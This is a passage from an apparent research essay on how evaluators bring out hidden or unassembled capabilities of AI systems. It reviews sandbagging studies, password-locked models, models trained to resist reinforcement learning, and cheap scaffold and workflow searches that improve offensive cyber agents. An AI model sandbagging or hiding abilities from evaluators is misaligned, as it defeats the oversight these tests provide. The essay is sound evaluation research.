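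Most of their attempts used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock others, even those with different passwords.

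Training on poor examples, such as answers from a weaker model, often left the locked model well below its full performance, however many examples the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

Evaluators who have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked badly for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one so weak at mathematics that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to learn from. Anyone who improves an orchestration by trial and error faces the same difficulty, since the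 scores can't show which changes help unless some early plans at least partly work.

### Abilities that are harder to unlock

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need less compute. It tested them on password-locked models and on a tougher kind made by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, and combining techniques helped further. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not recover it. When the tougher models had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. One form that succeeded was anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests.

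An evaluator who had confirmed on multiple-choice questions that prompting was good enough would therefore have missed the coding ability. Reinforcement learning can also fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the actions that reinforcement learning would have rewarded. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example traces quickly recovered their hidden abilities.

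### A blind test

In a real evaluation, the testers don't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this uncertainty at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (performed below their ability in tests), and a separate team of three or four testers had to identify those two.

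The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They were right about one of the five models. They suspected all three models that were hiding nothing, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release, though it was concealing abilities on many tasks. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and were right about two. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

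Some of the errors came from the testers' expectations. One innocent model was a copy of a small model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so they took its weak results as a sign that it was hiding its capability.

Fine-tuning on one correct example was by far the best method. It exposed Cedar during the second stage, and later analysis showed that it would also have raised the score of the other concealing model, Oak, by 35 percentage points. But Oak held back only on security puzzles that required tools, and the testers ran out of time before they could train any model on those. The method therefore found only one of the two concealing models during the exercise, although it recovered every hidden ability when the researchers had time to apply it. A detection rate depends on the team and the time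 it has as well as on the technique.

One success in two is also compatible with almost any detection rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 to 99 per cent. In their commentary on the project, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom write that even the whole exercise, with ten models (including those in a practice round) and one team of testers, was too small to estimate a rate. They add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that come to conceal abilities in some other way.

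Oak's results also show a problem with the measure. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by only 13 points, and training on one example "recovered" more than two and a half times that gain. The training may have taught Oak something new, or brought out ability that even the password left unused. Either way, the score with the password is not a true maximum, though this doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what an attacker could achieve.

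Anti-refusal training, which had worked on the tougher models in *The Elicitation Game*, recovered nothing from Cedar or Oak, so how well a technique works evidently depends on how the ability was hidden. Fine-tuning on correct examples has worked most consistently, but the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that it may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks, where a perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. For a hazardous task, it would also require records of someone carrying out the task.

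### Testing with a stronger method than the attacker has

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to elicit hidden capabilities with stronger attacks than they expected models to face. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in which eight training methods had suppressed hazardous knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that tampered with its parameters or internal activity.

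The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Colleagues at the AI Security Institute then ran an attack whose details they had kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 versions. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and recovers little therefore has some reason to expect that people who can only write prompts will recover little too. The evidence is weaker than 65 independent cases would provide, because nearly all the versions were successive snapshots from eight training runs on the same model.

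Che and colleagues also found that the attacks tended to succeed and fail together. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the results of all eleven. If all eleven attacks failed, that would be much weaker evidence than eleven independent failures, as with the ten audit designs that shared one assumption.

Fine-tuning gives no such safety margin for a composite if the plan is the problem. In the code audit, an experimenter could fine-tune every reader and still miss the defect by showing each one only one function at a time.

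### Hidden abilities and unassembled ones

All these experiments use a single model whose ability somebody deliberately hid. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method tests only for abilities that a prompt could bring out, and may reveal little about gains from tools or a scaffold. Most of what a composite adds is a gain of that sort. A locked model already has the whole ability, which experimenters can confirm by entering the password. They have no such check for a composite, where perhaps no component can do the whole task and nobody may ever have written the plan that would let the components do it together.

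The experiments still help with part of the problem. In the terms borrowed from searches at sea, bringing out more of each component's ability raises s, the chance that an attempt succeeds when the experimenters use a working plan. It has much less effect on c, the chance that they try such a plan at all, and d can never exceed c.

### A matching test for composites

Researchers could measure the missing part with a similar design. They would choose a task that a group of weak models can do under a known orchestration, then give fresh teams the task and the same models but not the orchestration. They would record how many teams found a working plan within a fixed budget, and how much time and money each success took. The proportion that succeeded would estimate d for teams of that kind with that budget. The task could be harmless, and false alarms would be less of a problem than they were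 for the AI Security Institute's testers, because repeated success at the task would show that a plan works.

If 3 of 12 teams succeed, the estimate of d is 0.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. The table shows this and other possible results. The last column uses the formula for updating on a failure to give the probability that a working orchestration exists, starting from an even chance. The brackets show its range across the confidence interval.

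| Teams that succeed | Estimate of d | 95% interval for d | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.50) |
| 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.49) |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.95 | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.36) |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 0.74 to 1 | 0 (0 to 0.21) |
| 30 of 120 | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.45) |

Twelve teams would be enough to show that a detection rate is poor. If three of them succeeded, even the upper end of the interval for d would leave a 0.30 probability that the capability is present after a failed test. To establish that d is at least 0.99, about 300 teams would all have to succeed, by the rule of three. If each team consisted of three engineers working for a month, even twelve teams would take three years of an engineer's time.

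The test would tend to overstate d, because it can only use orchestrations that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. Researchers could partly correct for this by choosing orchestrations that took a long time to find. They would also have to avoid published ones. For example, the method that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks would have been an excellent choice in the summer of 2025, but engineers and newer models may now know it.

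They would also have to decide how much to withhold. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish a prompt that brings out an ability, such as asking a model to translate like a professional, from one that supplies it, such as giving the model a French–English dictionary. The two-rule strategy in the Tower of Hanoi prompts was more like the dictionary. If an attacker would have such a strategy, the fresh teams should have it too.

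Teams that know a solution exists will probably persist longer than experimenters who suspect there is none. The organisers could hide which tasks are solvable by mixing in tasks for which nobody knows a working orchestration. They should also use several solvable tasks, because twelve teams working on a single task can't show whether the detection rate depends on the task. If every team finds the plan for some tasks and no team finds it for others, adding teams won't raise the detection rate.

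A short search of the literature found no published experiment of this kind, though several include parts of the design. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong AI models build scaffolds for a fixed weaker model, which then answered questions about what people in short stories believe and want. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 runs. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and every combination of builder and platform produced a gain. But the researchers did not withhold a known solution, so they could not count any run as a definite success. Much of the gain came from moving work into ordinary code, and on one set of questions the best scaffolds reduced the task to fixed rules.

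Using AI models as the fresh teams would make hundreds of trials affordable. But the trials would measure those models' detection rate, and human experimenters working with the same models might have a higher one.

A security contest provides a precedent with human developers. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how seven AI agents, two of them entered by the organisers, attempted 20 puzzles. Four agents solved 19 each. The designer of one reported working on it for 17 hours, and the team behind another reported about 500 hours, so the time needed to reach the same result can vary widely. However, the entrants chose their own models, whereas a test of d would have to keep the models fixed.

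*Unsatz* (2026) comes closest to reporting the relevant detection rate, though it studied scientific discovery by AI agents, not orchestration. The agents had to work out a mechanism that the testers already knew. Those that started fresh succeeded in 4 of 35 studies, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 26 per cent. Agents that already had a correct solution to a related problem succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. If searches for orchestrations work in the same way, a detection rate measured on teams that start fresh will underestimate how often attackers succeed when they have already seen a similar task solved.

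## Elicitation budgets: how effort changes the score

The chance that experimenters find a working orchestration depends on how much effort they put into the search. The main parts of an elicitation budget are the tokens a system may use in one attempt, the number of attempts, the hours of engineering, the number of orchestrations tried, any further training of the models, and access to a checker that recognises a correct result. Most of the measurements come from single models with tools, so they show how far a test with a small budget can underrate a system, but not how much a composite would gain from a larger one.

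### Tokens, attempts and a checker

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured three of these parts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six leading models on five benchmarks, all with the same simple scaffold. A model could keep submitting new answers during an attempt. In half of the attempts, the system told it whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer was saved. The team also calculated the effect of splitting one long attempt into ten short ones with the same total number of tokens. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

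| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Resubmitting without a checker | Resubmitting with a checker | Ten short attempts instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1M to 10M) | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5M) | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10M) | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
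| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |

No single way of increasing effort helped on every benchmark. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, but making ten separate attempts raised the success rate by 28 points. A tester who increased only the number of tokens would have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

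The checker made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The table understates its value, though, because the scores without a checker count the model's best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Someone using the model in practice would not know which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, the success rate fell on most of the benchmarks. The gains from ten short attempts also depend on someone recognising which one worked.

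Security tasks often come with a checker, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and models do better on them with larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 55 per cent would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, and cost between about $250 and $1,500 per attempt at the same prices.

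Long tasks need the largest budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needed millions, and a week's work would need billions, so a low token limit rules out the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models could complete longer security tasks. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

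### A simulated attack with 100 million tokens

AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts at this range, each with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100 million limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts.

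McFadyen and colleagues used a numerical rule to decide whether scores had levelled off. If y(B) is the average score with a budget of B tokens, the slope at the largest budget is

(y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept growing at its current rate. Remaining growth is classed as weak if the slope is below 1. On The Last Ones, three of the five models still had slopes above 1 at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, and the later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

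With five attempts at 32 steps, one extra step in one attempt raises the average by 0.6 points and the slope by 2.1, so a model counts as level only if none of its attempts completed another step after 50 million tokens. This rule is strict, but with only five attempts a model could meet it by chance. Even if 45 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's attempts would normally make further progress in that range, there is still a 5 per cent chance that none of five would. The largest budget therefore showed no ceiling for most of the models and only weak evidence of one for Sonnet 4.5.

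### How to read a curve of score against budget

A score at a single budget cannot show whether a system lacks an ability or ran out of resources. The same is true of a gap between two systems' scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a test that gave agents up to 32 times the usual time limit on Terminal-Bench. The extra time closed most of the gap between harnesses, so the better harness scored higher at the usual limit mostly because it saved time.

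If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test stopped too early and the result is only a lower bound on capability. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with diminishing returns. Beyond some point, starting a new session helped more than continuing an old one. The score from one long session can therefore level off even when using the same tokens for new sessions would still raise it.

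A flat curve is evidence only about the kind of design that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or poor handling of long conversations can create a plateau. A poor plan, such as showing each reader in the code audit only one function at a time, can also create one.

### What $36 of computing bought

In most tests of dangerous capabilities, the tester fixes the system's design, but a real attacker could keep improving it. The Princeton-led study *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much such improvement would help an attacker with very little money. The attacker's budget was eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, which cost less than $36. The attacker had one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and no help from people or stronger models.

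The tasks came from the set of high-school security puzzles that Turtayev and colleagues had used. Wei and colleagues kept 36 for the test and let the attacker practise on another 54. The original system solved 58 per cent of the test puzzles in a single attempt. They then compared five ways of spending the allowance:

- making more attempts;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure;
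- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign its own workflow, meaning the sequence of planning, reasoning and tool use.

Rewriting the prompt worked best. The allowance could raise the share of puzzles solved by more than 40 per cent of its starting value, to over 80 per cent. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts, since the original system had only one. But rewriting the prompt did better than repeating the same one, so the model was learning something from its failures.

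An attacker can use this method only where failure has little consequence, for example when studying a copied file on their own computer. It doesn't work on a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords. There, the attacker would have to improve the AI system in advance, through fine-tuning or a new workflow, and Wei and colleagues found that such preparation usually needs more computing.

The attacker's model solved only 33 of the practice puzzles, but five rounds of fine-tuning on those solutions were enough to improve its results on the test puzzles. After ten rounds, its answers had become less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Testers therefore can't measure the gain from each part of a budget separately and add the gains up, because increasing one part can make another less useful.

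The redesigned workflow also beat the original, even though the same 32-billion-parameter model did the redesigning. Progress was erratic because the only feedback on each design was its success rate. Wei and colleagues say they explored only a small part of what an attacker could change. Turtayev and colleagues did better on nearly the same puzzles with a stronger model and a design improved by hand.

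### Automatic searches for better designs

The workflow experiment followed a method called ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024. One model, the meta agent, writes a program that organises another model's work. The researchers score the program on practice tasks, and the meta agent uses the earlier programs and their scores to write the next one. AFlow, another early method, searches over workflows arranged as graphs of connected steps.

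Their successors can change more of the system. *ADIAS* (2026) compares several of them. SkillOpt edits only a document of advice for the agent. Agentic Harness Engineering also changes tools and memory, and Meta-Harness can rewrite the entire harness. DGM-Hyperagents can also change how it generates improvements. *AgentFactory* (2026) searches over the choice and fine-tuning of the models as well as the workflow, and reports an average gain of 9.1 per cent over existing methods on eight benchmarks.

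Public leaderboards let us compare automatic searches with skilled engineers. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, design harnesses for the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, starting from two published designs. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two Claude models completed.

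| Model | Hand-built, lowest | Hand-built, highest | Starting designs | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 35.5 | 28.3 and 33.7 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 81.8 | 62.9 and 74.7 | 76.4 |

The search added little to the best human work. For Haiku it gained 2.1 points, or about two tasks, and for Opus it finished second, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the first-place result from its published code. They searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which probably inflated the new harnesses' scores.

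The differences among the hand-built designs are much larger. Haiku completed 13.9 per cent of the tasks with one design and 35.5 per cent with another. Experimenters who write one sensible harness for a hazardous task could get a score anywhere in such a range, and they have no leaderboard to compare it against. An automatic search can get them a score near the top of the range without a specialist's help.

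No study here varied only the hours of engineering, so the value of an extra week is unknown. In the security contest described earlier, two teams reached about the same score after roughly 17 and 500 hours. The information that designers receive may matter more than their hours. In an experiment on sorting texts into categories, Lee and colleagues gave the designing agent either the code and scores of earlier designs, or those plus full records of what the model had done. The best design scored 41.3 per cent without the records and 56.7 per cent with them. Proposals that didn't build on one another reached 44.2 per cent at best, from the same number of tests. Experimenters who record only whether each orchestration passed or failed are therefore likely to search badly, however many they try.

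### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

Developers now train models to work as agents. These models need less help from a scaffold, so the gap between a simple test and a thorough one may close. Some evidence supports this. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, newer models gained less than older ones from ten short attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly better with a single long attempt.

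But Opus 4.6 was a leading model, and its score on Terminal-Bench still varied by 24 points between hand-built harnesses. AISI reports that newer models also gain more from large token budgets. For strong models, a simple scaffold may now be adequate in some fields, but a test with a low token limit is more misleading than it used to be.

The scaffold still matters a great deal for weak models. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on seven business tasks, such as approving budget requests and writing tests for websites. A frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studied each small model's failures and rewrote its scaffold. Each search cost $20, and the team kept the best result of three. The table gives the average success rate on tasks that the search had not used.

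| Model | General-purpose harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 26.9 | 74.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 89.7 | Not tested |

Gemma's success rate at finding anomalies in sensor data rose from 5.0 to 99.4 per cent when a new harness replaced the general-purpose one. The new harness gave Gemma a purpose-built search tool, cut its tools from more than 40 to seven, and explained how the database named its tables. Testers who used only the general-purpose harness would have had seemingly good evidence that Gemma could not do the task.

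Ministral, the weakest of the three, gained least, and on two tasks it scored zero before and after. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also gained almost nothing from Naptime. Scaffolding therefore seems most useful for mid-range models, which can follow a good plan but can't reliably make one. Many of the open-weight models an attacker would consider are probably in this range, so a simple test may be least reliable for them. The evidence covers only a few models, though, and the business tasks were fairly repetitive. In a controlled comparison, success with an adapted harness fell from 89.1 to 68.0 per cent as the work became more varied.

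The searches also depended on a strong designer model. When Yang and colleagues used a cheaper model for that role, the harnesses got worse, even though the team could afford more rounds of improvement. An attacker without access to a frontier model would lose some of the benefit, but probably not all of it. The Princeton team's model improved its own workflow, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to edit its own harness and did about as well as Meta-Harness on the text-sorting task.

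None of the successful harnesses divided the work among several agents, although the search allowed it, so the gains in the table came from better instructions and tools for a single model. Yang and colleagues suspect that small models are poor at managing other agents, but they say the designer may instead have been bad at organising such groups. A useful combination could therefore exist even though the search did not find one.

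### When a budget is large enough

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders may be able to misuse a model to cause harm even if the developer's own staff can't, because an attacker may put in much more effort. When the company tests its safeguards, it therefore gives the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. It also recommends using testers who did not build the safeguards, since they are less likely to share the builders' blind spots. Both ideas would suit a decomposition experiment, but neither determines how large the elicitation budget should be.

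Wei and colleagues propose a more definite rule. Testers should keep increasing the number of attempts and the number of steps in each until the score stops improving, and should publish evidence that it has stopped. AISI is developing a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget", by checking whether more computing power still increases the number of tasks a model can solve.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget for each attempt grows, this cost falls at first, because very short attempts rarely succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is good for someone who wants many successes cheaply, but too low for finding out what a system can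 do. If $10 attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time and $60 attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, the cost per success is $50 for the $10 attempts and $100 for the $60 attempts, but an attacker with one chance would choose the $60 attempt.

None of these rules specifies how many ways of combining models to try. If a composite gives each reader a single function, its score will soon stop improving, which satisfies the stopping rule even though dividing the work that way cannot find the defect. Experimenters could extend the rule by plotting the best score so far against the number of different ways of dividing the work they have tried, and stopping only after several new ones fail to raise it. The new ones would preferably come from people who had not seen the earlier ones.

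## What evaluators, outside teams and attackers gain by searching

Nobody searches for a working orchestration forever, and when people stop depends on what success is worth to them. A simple rule is to try another orchestration as long as

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt

Suppose designing and testing one more orchestration costs $2,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of working. A tester who would win a $50,000 prize for success stops, because the attempt is worth only $500 on average. Someone with the same models and skill who values success at $1 million continues, because the same attempt is worth $10,000 to them.

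Each failure also lowers the next design's chance of success, because it makes it less likely that a working orchestration exists. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one is within reach and that, if it is, each new design independently has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding. The first design then has the 1 per cent chance used above. The table shows when searchers with different rewards would stop, again using invented figures.

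| Value of success | Designs tried | Total cost | Detection rate | Probability that one exists after they all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $250,000 | 21 | $42,000 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| $1 million | 109 | $218,000 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| $10 million | 228 | $456,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If a tester with a reward of $250,000 gives up after 21 designs, an attacker who values success at $1 million and works through the same list still has about a one in three chance of finding a design that works. The table assumes that searchers learn nothing from failed designs. In practice they often learn how to improve the next one, which helps whoever can afford the early failures.

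The value of a successful search also depends on the searcher's alternatives. Barnett and Thiergart point out that skilled attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend months getting more out of an AI system. They expect attackers to invest heavily only if the system offers something new or saves a lot of money, which even a system below human level could do by automating work on a large scale.

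### What testers gain from success and failure

A developer's staff may gain little by showing that a group of supposedly harmless models can do a hazardous task. The finding could delay a release or force the company to withdraw a product, whereas if they find nothing, the company's plans don't change. The company would benefit from finding the problem before an attacker does, but that benefit is distant and uncertain.

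Outside testers have less reason to want a reassuring result, but they may have only brief access to a model. If a design takes a week to build and access lasts three weeks, they can try only three designs, however much they would value a success.

Security companies and academics usually gain more from a positive finding, which can attract customers or lead to a publication. AISLE, for example, sells the kind of system that its tests of small models favoured. Such teams have an incentive to keep searching, but also to present a marginal result as a success.

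Other people can check a success by rerunning the orchestration, whatever the motives of the team that found it. Repeating a failed experiment shows only that the same designs still fail, so to judge whether the team searched hard enough, readers depend on its account of what it tried.

Published accounts often leave this out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts it examined gave the test date. Of the full texts on reasoning models, 21.2 per cent said whether the model's reasoning was switched on. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or a setting.

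The papers also tended to test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

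The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most of the tests were run. In the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because these papers were more careful than the rest, or because the estimated dates for the others are too late. The audit also can't show why researchers chose older models, or whether any particular result would change with a newer model.

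Decomposition experiments use weak models on purpose. But the weak models available to attackers improve each year, so a paper that doesn't date its tests or name its models soon becomes hard to use. Leaving out details of the set-up is a bigger problem, because several small handicaps can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine settings that each preserve 95 per cent of a model's performance. If their effects are independent, which the audit calls a simplification, only 63 per cent remains.

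### Advantages that testers have

Testers can make up for a smaller reward if each of their attempts is more likely to work, and access to models without safety training helps with this. An attacker who uses a hosted model has some attempts refused and may lose the account.

Testers also often know the right answer. If they planted the defect in the code audit, they can see at once which reader came close and use that to improve the design. An attacker looking for an unknown defect has to work out which reports are real. Testers can legally hire specialists, buy commercial tools and discuss their difficulties openly with colleagues.

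A group of weak models would often include open-weight ones. Attackers have the same access to these as testers do, and no company can close their accounts. Testers still know the answer and can work in the open, but these advantages may not make up for a search much shorter than the attackers'.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs with few resources, but perhaps not the agencies of a large state. Evaluators also don't know how capable those agencies are, because the information is secret. A failed test is therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about states, and evaluators who report one should say which attackers the result covers.

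### What contests and prizes bring in

Evaluators can extend a search by paying outsiders to join it. Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 in prizes at a security contest they organised for AI agents and human teams in March 2025. They chose puzzles expecting their own agent, React&Plan, to solve about half. It solved 14 of the 20, and four other agents each solved 19. An in-house test with React&Plan alone would have understated what AI agents could do in that contest by five puzzles.

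But one of those four was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, which Petrov and Volkov's colleagues had entered with a prompt for such puzzles. Trying a second tool in-house would have closed the gap. All four nearly reached the maximum, so the contest was too easy to show whether the best entrants had found anything better.

A harder contest later that month did separate them. An outside agent called CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Claude Code solved 5 and React&Plan solved 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that their entries did badly because they had not built them to work with other machines over a network, which about two thirds of the challenges required. If the organisers had relied on their own three entries, they could easily have blamed the low scores on the abilities of AI agents rather than on the missing network support.

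The prize money does not explain why people took part. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, and *CAI* (2025) reports that it won $750 in the first contest, or $1.50 per hour of development. They were building the system anyway and competed for only three hours. Petrov and Volkov invited nine security start-ups, expecting them to value the publicity, but none accepted. The organisers suspect that these companies already had customers or better ways to prove their worth. CAI came from a start-up that had approached the organisers itself. So a contest mostly attracts people who have their own reason to build the system, and may miss companies whose best methods are trade secrets.

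Small prizes can bring in many ideas. In *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered between $250 and $1,000 for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave awards to nine, at a total cost of $3,750. For a decomposition experiment, a variety of ideas could be more useful than extra attempts with one design. However, an example of misbehaviour is probably much easier to produce than a working orchestration for a hard task. Organisers of a decomposition bounty would also want to use a harmless task, so that they don't pay people to invent and circulate a method of causing harm.

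### One researcher's composite and one model's two scores

ARC-AGI, a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, provides two more examples of what a better arrangement can add. Both used strong models, so they show how much searching can change a score, but they don't show what weak models can do together.

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives a system a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a composite that one independent researcher built over several months. In February 2026 the composite held the highest verified score, 72.9 per cent, at $38.99 per puzzle. The next-highest entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 per cent.

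The composite produces up to 29 answers to each puzzle. It gets some by giving a model the grids as text, some by giving it a picture, and the rest by asking it for a program that carries out the rule. When the composite uses all 29, GPT-5.2 supplies 21, Google's Gemini 3 Preview seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read every answer and the reasoning behind it, and each picks the two it rates most likely to be right. The rules allow two guesses, so the composite submits the two answers with the most support.

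The final stage matters because on the hardest puzzles most answers are often wrong in the same way. On a public set of 167 test grids, this judging method solved seven more than a majority vote. Land also tried several sensible designs that worked less well, including a judge that looked for sound logic, a panel of judges from different companies, and prompts that prescribed how to reason. A team with less time might have settled for one of them.

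GPT-5.2 alone, on its highest setting, scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per puzzle, so the composite scored 20 points higher for about 20 times the price. Most of the other leading entries were single models, so the composite led partly because few people had entered one. Land notes that newer single models were already narrowing the gap at a much lower cost.

The second example involves one model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

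The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result with the Standard harness.

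ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Confusing the two can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. In a dangerous-capability test, the lower score would have been a serious underestimate, and testers who insisted on a neutral set-up would have had no reason to suspect it.

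Contests provide less evidence about weak models. *CAI* reports that open-source models mostly solved only the easier of 23 security challenges. The paper suggests that the models may have abilities its tests did not bring out, but doesn't show that they do.

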